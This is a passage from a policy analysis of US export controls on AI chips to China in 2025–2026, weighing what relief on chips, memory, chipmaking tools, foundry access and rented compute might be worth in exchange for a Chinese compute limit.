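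BIS implemented this in its January 2026 rule on case-by-case review, which also covers other chips with similar performance, up to set limits on TPP (21,000) and memory bandwidth.

The government collects the 25% as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January rule requires a laboratory test that brings each shipment to the United States first, so the chips become American imports. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) describes the proclamation that Trump signed under a law on imports and national security. The arrangement imposes the 25% when the chips enter the country. An import duty avoids the most obvious form of the constitutional objection to the H20 payment, although it serves much the same purpose.

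By November 2026 Washington had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the tariff had applied to the full sale price of every chip, the US government would have received about $600 million. However, Beijing has restricted imports of the H200, and some 600,000 of them were waiting in Hong Kong for its approval.

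On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left sales of these products to China out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

If a company could link all 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong into one system and run them at 40% of their top speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025, in about five days. No company could easily build such a system, and the chips were meant for several buyers. But Washington was prepared to let this much processing power into China without any agreement on the size of the models that Chinese companies could train with it.

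Under the January rule, buyers must screen customers and remote users and show that the chips will not go to the Chinese military. These terms restrict who may use an H200, but an approved company could still train the largest model its chips allowed. The volume cap, set at half of the seller's American sales, looks more like a compute limit and resembles a ratio cap, but it compares sales of only one product. It leaves out Chinese-made chips, chips rented abroad and the newer generations of chips that Nvidia sells to Americans. Total American compute could grow quickly while the cap stayed the same, or shrink while China bought more chips from Huawei.

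Ya Libnan's report calls the H200 arrangement "a special licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing", but its details point more towards an American decision that followed the Busan meeting and months of lobbying by Huang. The report names no Chinese concession in return. Beijing had therefore not promised to admit the chips, let alone to limit what its companies did with them.

### Beijing, May 2026

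Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Specialists had expected export controls and AI safety to be prominent, according to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University. The White House's published account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists an initial order of 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases through 2028, and new boards to manage trade and investment, but nothing on AI or chips.

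China would also "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, a much weaker commitment than the elimination of controls that the White House had announced after Busan. By then Washington had bargained for rare earths in London, Busan and Beijing and had traded some of its chip controls for them, but it was still short of them.

The two governments agreed in May to begin official talks on AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) said the visit helped make the approach to AI issues more pragmatic. DigiChina's contributors were more cautious, calling the promise of the new consultation channels uncertain. Neither account describes a link between the talks and the chip controls.

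### Washington, September 2026

The September meeting produced the first specific results on AI. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same two items in almost the same words but calls the technology AI.

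The agreement was thin, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A compute limit would have been a far larger guardrail than anything proposed. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the working groups were valuable because they might stop disputes from escalating.

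Neither government's list mentions AI chips. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) includes technology competition among the issues the meeting left unresolved. The leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) argues that this pushed technology restrictions, tariffs and minerals into the next round of negotiations. American officials were again complaining that rare-earth deliveries had fallen short.

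The extension indirectly involves one chip control, the affiliates rule. China's list refers to extending the results of the Kuala Lumpur trade talks, where negotiators had agreed, a few days before Busan, to suspend the rule. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026 and now presumably runs until 10 January 2027, like the rest of the truce. It is still part of an exchange for rare earths and trade peace.

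### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described the AI dialogue in more detail on 10 November, shortly before the third meeting. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. Such talks would be close to what Singer and the Brookings paper had recommended.

Six days later the Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule. In a statement carried by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the United States had departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents. The ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", but did not name any, and asked Washington to return to consultation. The foreign ministry called the rule coercion and an attempt to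 apply American law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

It is unclear which consensus the ministry meant. China's own list from September contains no American promise to leave chip controls as they were. Beijing may have understood the truce to rule out new restrictions, or Trump may have said something in private, but the published record doesn't support either reading very well. This ambiguity is one drawback of trading controls through summit understandings rather than a written agreement.

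Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a short summary that does not describe them. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This resembles the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons but is broader. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The new agreement restricts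 the use of AI in war but would allow either country to train models of any size.

Chips seem to have come up too. Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence after Trump took a "very firm line", which suggests that someone had asked for a more advanced one. But he presented the military understanding as separate from the contest over technology, with "nothing to do with competition". Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who thought the two sides might prefer to start with something easier than AI and export controls, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust.

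### Whether Washington has ever traded chips for restraint

The AI commitments of 2026 are the best evidence that the United States has traded chip controls for Chinese concessions on AI, but the order of events makes a trade unlikely. China agreed to a dialogue, an incident channel and human involvement in military decisions during a year in which its companies could buy the H200, and access to the chips may have made Beijing more willing to talk. However, Trump approved H200 sales five months before the Beijing meeting, and no reported term linked the approval to anything China did about AI. The military commitment came in Shenzhen, three days after Washington had tightened the controls, when Beijing would have had good reason to withhold it if it had been trading restraint for chips.

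A secret agreement to limit compute would be hard to reconcile with how both governments have behaved, though it is possible, since summits often involve more than the fact sheets list. Washington's new rule aims to prevent large-scale Chinese training by withholding chips, and the Chinese ministries have complained about the rule without suggesting that they had accepted any limit and were owed relief in return.

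The United States has bargained over chip controls since 2025, which undermines the claim that they are purely a matter of national security. The administration traded them directly for minerals in London and Busan. With the H20 and H200, it granted relief to China but took payment from Nvidia, so those arrangements look more like terms imposed on an exporter than a deal between states. Nvidia can pay a tariff, but a compute limit would need an agreement with the Chinese government, because only the government can restrain Chinese AI developers.

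Little of the relief touched the older controls. Washington had imposed the software curbs, the H20 licence requirement and the affiliates rule only months earlier, so withdrawing them largely restored the position of early 2025. Only the H200 decision clearly went further. Beijing did much the same with its October rare-earth rules. Both governments have learned to create a restriction and then trade it away, which gives them something to offer without reopening what they care about most. China would probably want more than the removal of a recent restriction in return for limiting its compute, because the limit would be a new and lasting burden on its companies.

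The remote-access rule could be the next restriction that Washington trades away. Trump and Xi are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the truce ends on 10 January 2027, shortly before the rule's deadlines for public comments and for existing data centres. Washington could therefore soften the rule before it takes full effect. Judging by the past eighteen months, Beijing would expect to offer rare earths or purchases in return. American negotiators would have to ask for a compute limit if they wanted one, and they have not yet done so in public.

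## What relief on chips, memory, tools and foundry access would each be worth

If American negotiators asked for a compute limit, they could offer five main things in return: finished AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chipmaking tools, access to foreign foundries, and permission to rent chips abroad. These differ in how much compute they would give China and how soon, whether Washington could take them back, how they would affect Chinese industry, and how much Beijing wants them.

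Analysts usually compare AI chips in H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a chip by its rated speed relative to Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one. The unit ignores memory and software, so it tends to overstate the usefulness of Huawei's chips, whose software is less mature, and to understate that of the H20, which is slow but has plenty of memory.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had access to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents before the November 2026 rule, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 900,000 came from Chinese chip designers, 460,000 from legal imports, 450,000 from smuggling and just over a million from chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 through 2025, but the true figure could be less than half or more than double that. Some of what Washington might offer would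 therefore replace chips that Chinese companies already get illegally.

### What limits Huawei's output

A finished Ascend processor needs logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and memory to supply them with data. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes most of the logic dies and appears to have enough capacity. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Ascend production would need at most 20,000.

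SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, is a bigger problem than its capacity. Defects fall roughly evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In a study of Huawei's chip roadmap, the research group Epoch AI calculates that a defect rate that leaves 70% of small phone chips working would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. Dies of that size are about the largest a factory can make. Huawei's Ascend 910C used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the 950, uses two of about 400, which would roughly double the yield at the same defect rate, from 18% to 35%.

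Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but only about 240,000 with Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which restricts them mainly to the stage of inference in which a model reads a prompt. The remaining 510,000 or so depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or has smuggled since, although Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures speculative. It expects the stockpile to run out this year.

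China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is trying to fill the gap. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to sources quoted in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). In testing, the memory performed more like the previous generation. CXMT has since begun small-scale production and plans a large increase in 2027, TrendForce reports, but in late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*).

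Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM, by 20% to 50% in two months during a memory shortage, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Peddie's *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (2026) reports that in early December Huawei told prospective buyers of a later model, the 960DT, to find their own HBM.

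Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Congressional testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June puts Huawei's output much lower, at 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or very roughly 140,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents. Estimates of Chinese output are rough, but by either one, even modest relief would be large compared with what Huawei can make.

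### Finished chips

A delivered chip adds compute as soon as a data centre can install it. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's whole 2026 output, but less than 3% of Nvidia's. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, licences reportedly cap each customer at 75,000 chips, which would allow the ten approved companies 750,000 in total. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate of almost a million chips under the January rule.

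Larger sales would change the balance of AI compute between the two countries. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The 1.2 figure assumes very large Chinese purchases, which Beijing's import restrictions have so far prevented.

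Washington can stop further shipments of chips but cannot recall those already delivered. Nvidia has software that reports which country a chip is in, but Tang and Tran note that it cannot disable the chip and seems to work only on the Blackwell generation. Nvidia could also withhold repairs and updates, though nobody knows how well Chinese engineers would manage without them. Age is a more reliable limit. IFP found that recent generations of chips have been useful for training leading models for about four years, so the H200, released in 2024, would be useful for that until about 2028. The chips could still run models after that, but they would never help China make more chips.

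Lutnick defended chip sales to China as a way to keep it dependent on American technology. IFP doubts that they would reduce Chinese chip production, because Huawei already cannot meet demand and Beijing can require companies to buy domestic chips. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing has already made some import approvals conditional on buying domestic chips. Sales may have a larger effect on Chinese software than on chip production. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers helping, and went back to Nvidia. Developers who have no alternative to Huawei will find its faults and help fix them, and Nvidia sales would slow this.

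Chinese companies want advanced chips more than their government does. The Hudson Institute testimony says leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called access to these chips their main constraint. But the government has left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, so it is unlikely to accept a compute limit to get more of them. It might be more tempted by the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip that IFP calculated would be over 12 times as powerful as the H20 and about twice as powerful as the H200.

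### Memory

Imported HBM would let Huawei finish processors that it can otherwise only partly make. The smaller version of the 950DT uses four stacks of HBM and is about half as fast as an H100, so a million stacks would complete 250,000 processors, equivalent to about 125,000 H100s, before losses in assembly. Matching the H200s in Hong Kong would take nearly five million stacks. Huawei should benefit within months, because the logic dies are available and the slow part, making the memory, would already be done.

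Epoch AI's work suggests an upper bound on what relief on HBM would be worth. Epoch found that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply to it in 2028, its output would rise from just under one million H100-equivalents a year to about 11 million. Legal imports on that scale would have the same effect, provided SMIC and the packaging companies kept up. But the memory would cost more than $40 billion, and a licence would only let Chinese buyers compete for HBM, which is so scarce worldwide that even Nvidia is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip.

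Washington could withdraw permission to export memory at any time, but China could keep the stacks it had already stockpiled. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that Samsung alone shipped seven million stacks to China in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 controls and their start. At eight stacks each, that was enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than all the Ascends Huawei made in 2025. An open-ended suspension of the memory controls could therefore give China a year's supply before anyone detected a violation. A quarterly quota that matched what Chinese factories were using would limit the stockpile to a few months' supply.

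Imported memory would help Huawei and Cambricon while taking business from CXMT. Chinese chip designers are testing CXMT's memory even though it will probably cost more than foreign equivalents, because they cannot get enough of anything better. If they could import memory legally, they would have less reason to buy from CXMT and fund its improvement, unless Beijing made them. Washington might see CXMT's loss as a benefit, but the imports would also strengthen Nvidia's Chinese competitors. RANE, a risk intelligence firm, expected memory relief to help Chinese chipmakers compete globally.

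Beijing wants high-bandwidth memory (HBM) enough to have pressed for it in the 2025 trade talks. SemiAnalysis found it significant that Beijing did not press for lithography tools or access to TSMC instead. Popa's article says Chinese companies can pay several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market.

### Foundry orders

While memory is scarce, foundry access would do more to improve each Chinese processor than to increase the number made. Epoch AI estimates that the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits about twice as many transistors per square millimetre as SMIC's best process in mass production. Nvidia's 2026 chips also have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. If Huawei could match that ratio, the HBM it gets from Chinese factories this year, which is enough for 240,000 processors, would support about 325,000 H100-equivalents, up from 120,000.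 This estimate is generous because part of Nvidia's advantage comes from its chip designs.

The gain would also take time, because adapting a processor to a new TSMC process usually takes a year or more, and manufacturing then takes months. Huawei could reorder older 7-nanometre dies sooner, but those would add little while SMIC has spare capacity.

A foundry makes chips to order, so Washington could end this relief by blocking the next quarter's orders. TSMC would also know how many dies it had made, which would help anyone counting Chinese compute. The remaining danger is again that China could stockpile chips. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, and was still building Ascend chips with TSMC dies in 2025.

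Foundry access would help Huawei's chip designers but not China's factories, because orders placed with TSMC would take work from SMIC, which improves its processes partly through practice. That may explain why nobody has reported a Chinese request for foundry access. Huawei has already lost access to TSMC once, and Beijing has since spent years trying to prevent that from happening again.

### Chipmaking tools

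Tools add almost no compute in the year they arrive, because a factory has to install them, adjust its process and raise its yields, which often takes a year or more. After that they produce chips for many years, but they need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers. The seller could degrade a factory by withdrawing this support, though the effect would be slow and Chinese engineers would learn to manage without some of that support.

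China has substitutes for some tools but not for the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions of these machines until after 2030, and thinks SMIC will not get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before then. SMIC could print finer patterns by repeating exposures on older machines, but this would slow production and cause more defects.

Export controls cover only some of the tools used to stack chips. China can freely import most of the machines that thin, align and bond wafers. The controls do cover the equipment that fills the vertical connections between layers with copper, and some of the equipment that etches them. The etching controls apply to the American company Lam Research but not to Tokyo Electron. Hess (2026) notes in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that restrictions on critical equipment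 are one of the difficulties China faces in trying to expand memory production.

Better tools could help CXMT process more wafers and make more usable memory from each one. Raising its yield from about 25% to SK Hynix's 70% would nearly triple its output from the same number of wafers, though yield depends as much on experience as on equipment. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If American tools brought output of that size forward by one year, they would be worth at least 20 times the H200s in Hong Kong. No plausible sale of H200s would be worth nearly as much, although the scenario is a rough calculation and nobody has shown that tools alone would have such an effect.

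Relief on tools would help SMIC and CXMT and hurt Chinese toolmakers such as Naura, which unveiled its own chip-bonding machine in March 2026. Chinese factories eagerly buy the tools that the controls still allow. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. RANE predicted in 2025 that Beijing would ask for relief on chipmaking equipment after asking for it on memory.

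### Rented compute

Renting was the largest of ChinaTalk's four channels, at about a million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. For example, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Many of these chips are already running, so relaxing the November rule could restore access to them immediately.

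This access could end just as fast. Cloud companies meter their customers' use to bill them, and Tang and Tran point out that they can in principle reduce or revoke access in real time. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) collects reports that, within about two weeks of the November rule, Nvidia had told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. This quick reaction suggests that a snapback would be credible. It also means that Washington cannot keep this offer in reserve for long, because capacity that operators have sold or rented out will take time to replace.

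A customer whose access is cut off keeps the models it has already trained. A Chinese company could finish a large training run, download the model and lose little if its access ended the next day.

Rented chips add nothing to China's factories and keep its developers using Nvidia's software. Rhodium Group modelled a policy in which American cloud companies rent compute to Chinese customers while Washington blocks smuggling and unregulated rentals. The ratio of US to Chinese compute would fall from seven in 2027 to five in 2030 if Chinese chip production grew slowly, or to three if it grew quickly. Under strict enforcement, which would also withdraw the H200 licences, the 2030 ratios would be 17 and five. This suggests that access to American chips is worth far more to China if its own production grows slowly, though renting accounts for only part of the difference between the two policies.

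Beijing objected strongly to the November rule, and remote access was second on the list of complaints that Beall heard. It is less certain that Beijing would concede much for remote access, since Chinese AI companies would then depend on equipment that Washington could turn off.

### What to offer early and what to hold back

| Relief | Compute added, and when | Can Washington take it back? | Effect on Chinese industry | How much Beijing wants it |
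|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | 600,000 H100-equivalents from the H200s in Hong Kong; within months | Future shipments only | Adds no production capacity; slows Huawei's software | Companies want them; the government restricts the H200 |
| HBM | About 125,000 H100-equivalents per million stacks; within months | Future shipments only; buyers can stockpile | Helps chip designers, hurts CXMT | A great deal; asked for it in 2025 |
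| Chipmaking tools | Little at first, potentially millions of H100-equivalents a year later | Hardly; withdrawing parts and service works slowly | Helps chip factories permanently, hurts toolmakers | Probably a great deal, but little direct evidence |
| Foundry access | Perhaps 200,000 H100-equivalents a year with 2026 memory; after a year or more | Yes, with each new order; buyers can stockpile | Helps chip designers, takes work from SMIC | No reported request |
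| Remote access | Up to about a million H100-equivalents; at once where the chips are running | Yes, at once, but trained models remain | Adds no production capacity | Objects to the ban; may distrust the dependence |

Remote access is the best candidate for an early instalment of relief. Washington could begin with data centres that already serve Chinese customers and need a licence by 17 February 2027. Short licences for named sites would restore some of the access China had in October without sending chips there, and would lapse unless Washington renewed them. If China broke the deal, the United States would lose only the compute used up to that point.

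Memory could follow in small quarterly quotas. It is riskier than renting, but Beijing has asked for it, and a quota on stacks would limit how many good processors China could complete. Finished chips are easy to count too, but Washington has already licensed the H200 for a 25% payment and would have to offer something better, such as the B30A, to get much in return. Foundry access fits later in a deal because China would need time to use it. It would also make any memory relief worth more, since each imported stack would go into a faster processor, so negotiators should value the two together.

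The United States should relax controls on chipmaking tools last, and probably never on the most advanced lithography machines. Once a new factory was producing chips, the United States would have little left to withdraw, and China would have more capacity to exceed any limit it had accepted. An older machine that China nearly has a substitute for is a more reasonable concession than one it cannot build before 2030.

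This ranking depends on how quickly AI develops. Rhodium describes the view, held by Anthropic and many supporters of the controls, that the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute before AI systems begin building their own successors. Someone who expects the next two years to be decisive might reverse the order, because tools delivered in 2027 would contribute too late to matter, while a few months of rented compute could be the most dangerous form of relief. This is a serious argument against a large first instalment, but a weaker one for selling tools, because the forecast could prove wrong after the machines have arrived.

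### What Beijing may want for the wrong reasons

The larger difficulty is that relief may be unattractive to Beijing for the same reasons it is safe for Washington. China has spent years trying to escape American controls, so it would naturally prefer a machine that keeps working after relations break down to a rental contract that the United States could end immediately. It may want tools because they are permanent, and memory because it would let Huawei replace Nvidia sooner, which are the reasons Washington gives for refusing to sell them. If so, China would see any package that the United States considered safe as a looser form of American control, and would offer little restraint in return.

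The 2025 trade talks only partly support this objection. Beijing asked for memory, which it would have to keep buying, and apparently did not press for lithography tools, which would have made it more independent. It may have thought the tools were out of reach. Or it may have cared most about that year's shortage, in which case even temporary relief would be worth something. Tang and Tran expect China to treat imported H200s as a stopgap while its own production grows, and China might still make concessions to get them.

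Chinese AI companies would also gain from getting compute now, whatever happens to the factories later. But the Chinese government would be the one negotiating, and it would have to decide that their shortage justified both a limit on compute and renewed dependence on American suppliers. Its treatment of the H200 suggests that it currently puts self-reliance first. Quarterly memory quotas look like the most promising compromise, since they would ease Huawei's memory shortage without giving China the means to end it. They would still require Washington to let suppliers sell memory to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival.

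## How China's own chip production changes the value of relief

As China gets better at making its own chips, Beijing may need American export relief less each year, and if Washington waits too long, it may have little left to trade. Whether that happens depends on how fast both Chinese production and the American offer grow.

One way to value the offer is to divide the compute China would have with relief by the compute it would have without relief. A result of 1 means relief adds nothing, and 2 means it doubles China's compute. If D is what China has without relief and R is what relief adds, the value is (D + R) / D, or 1 + R/D. Growth in Chinese production therefore lowers the value only if D grows by a larger percentage than R.

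### Rhodium's scenarios

The December 2026 projections by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group make this calculation possible. They compare a transactional policy, in which Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, with strict enforcement, which blocks remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. Both policies close off smuggling and unregulated renting. Each policy has two projections for 2030, one with slow growth in Chinese chip production and one with fast growth.

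Rhodium reports the results as a gap, which is compute installed in the United States divided by all compute available to Chinese firms.

| | Gap under the transactional policy | Gap under strict enforcement | Value of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 2030, slow Chinese production | 5 | 17 | 3.4 |
| 2030, fast Chinese production | 3 | 5 | 1.7 |

The last column is our own calculation, not Rhodium's. We divided the strict gap by the transactional one, assuming the American stock is the same under both policies. In 2027, for example, China would have a seventh of the American stock with relief and a twelfth without it, so relief would multiply China's stock by 12/7, or about 1.7.

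On these numbers, American leverage need not shrink. Relief would be worth about as much in 2030 as in 2027 if Chinese production grew fast, and twice as much if it grew slowly. This is because the compute that relief adds grows from an amount equal to about 6% of the American stock in 2027 to 13% or 14% in 2030, whether Chinese production grows fast or slowly. Presumably the American fleet that Chinese customers rented from would be expanding too.

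The calculation is rough. Rhodium rounds its gaps to whole numbers, so the 2030 value with fast production could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.2, too wide a range to tell whether it is above or below the 2027 figure. The value with slow production is at least 3, so rounding does not explain that increase. The result also depends on the assumption about the American stock. If rent from Chinese customers funded 10% more building by American cloud companies, the value of relief would be 10% higher. If the chips serving those customers would otherwise have gone to American data centres, the value of relief would be lower.

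The relief in these scenarios is mostly rented compute, plus the H200 licences that strict enforcement would take away. The ratios don't apply to memory or chipmaking tools. Relief on those would let China make more for itself, which would add to D in later years and reduce the value of Washington's next offer.

### What China would have without a deal

The baseline of strict enforcement would be hard to meet. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million H100s. That is well above the smuggling estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI.

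The public evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that the controls don't cover, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price typical only of AI servers.

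If smuggling on this scale continued, China would have more compute without a deal, and the offer would be worth less. For example, if leaks kept the 2027 gap at 10 instead of 12, the value of relief would fall from 1.7 to about 1.4. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of its two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. China would then get some of the compute without conceding anything.

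Estimates of the current gap differ too. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts it between 9 and 12, while Rhodium's strict scenario starts from 6. This may be partly because the paper defines a country's compute as its stock of processors, whereas Rhodium includes what Chinese firms can rent.

### Why a fixed offer fades

A fixed batch of chips would lose value much faster than access to a growing American fleet. Under Epoch AI's projections of what Huawei could make each year with Chinese memory, adding the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong to Huawei's annual output would multiply the total by 6 in 2026, by 1.6 in 2028 and, in the optimistic scenario, by 1.05 in 2030.

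An offer tied to American production would keep its value better. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about a hundred times what Huawei could make with Chinese memory. If Washington released 1% of Nvidia's output to China that year, it would add about as much computing power as Huawei could.

Nvidia's lead over Huawei stays large even as China's memory shortage eases. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, and Epoch expects this ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times, because its chips are improving faster. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

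These projections give some support to Rhodium's slow case, in which relief is worth most. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would be seven times Huawei's 2030 output in Epoch's optimistic scenario. Rhodium's fast case has only a fivefold gap under strict enforcement. The comparison is loose because Epoch measures one Chinese company's yearly output, while Rhodium measures everything Chinese firms can use.

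A deal that also capped China's total compute could keep it from using all the relief. Suppose a ratio cap held China to a fifth of American compute. If Chinese production grew slowly, relief would lift China from a seventeenth to a fifth, and it would get the full benefit. If production grew fast, China would reach a fifth without relief, and any relief would take it over the cap. American leverage over a ratio cap could therefore disappear by 2030, even though relief without a cap was still worth 1.7. A cap on single training runs would not have this effect, since China could use the extra chips for other work.

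Beijing also knows more than Washington about Chinese chip production. The more slowly it privately expected production to grow, the more reason it would have to accept a compute limit in return for export relief. American negotiators would have to guess what Beijing expected, and public estimates of Chinese production would not help them much.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish its output, and outside estimates for the same year differ by a factor of four.

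The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could produce 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written in July 2025, attributes much of the disagreement to the dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through other companies. SemiAnalysis estimated that stockpile at more than 2.9 million dies, enough for about 1.4 million of the two-die Ascend 910C, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The 200,000 estimate may be closer to what China could make alone, and the 800,000 estimate to what Huawei's customers received.

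Forecasts for 2026 have changed a lot. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected output to fall to about 300,000 unless smuggling or CXMT made up for the HBM shortage. That month, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Epoch AI's median estimate is now 1.5 million chips, which matches a report in *The Wall Street Journal*.

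| Year | Ascend chips | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis | Shipments, drawing on TSMC dies |
| 2025 | 200,000 | US government | Production capacity |
| 2025 | About 800,000 | Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis | Production, including foreign dies and memory |
| 2026 | About 300,000 | SemiAnalysis, in September 2025 | Forecast without more smuggling or CXMT memory |
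| 2026 | About 600,000 | Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc | Huawei's plan for the 910C alone |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI | All models, half of them with slower memory |

Much of the increase since 2025 comes from the chips with slower memory, so counting them as equal to a 910C overstates how far Huawei has solved its supply problem. The origin of the remaining memory is also unclear because, as Downing points out, Huawei sells HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer.

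The range is even wider in H100-equivalents. Adding the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would bring the total to 1.7 times Huawei's 2026 output on Epoch's estimate of 880,000, and to between 2.7 and 5.3 times on the much lower figures in the Hudson Institute testimony. Uncertainty about Huawei's output therefore affects the value of an offer at least as much as the choice between Rhodium's scenarios does.

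### What Beijing lets its companies buy

All these sums assume that China would take whatever Washington released. Since 2025 it has often declined to.

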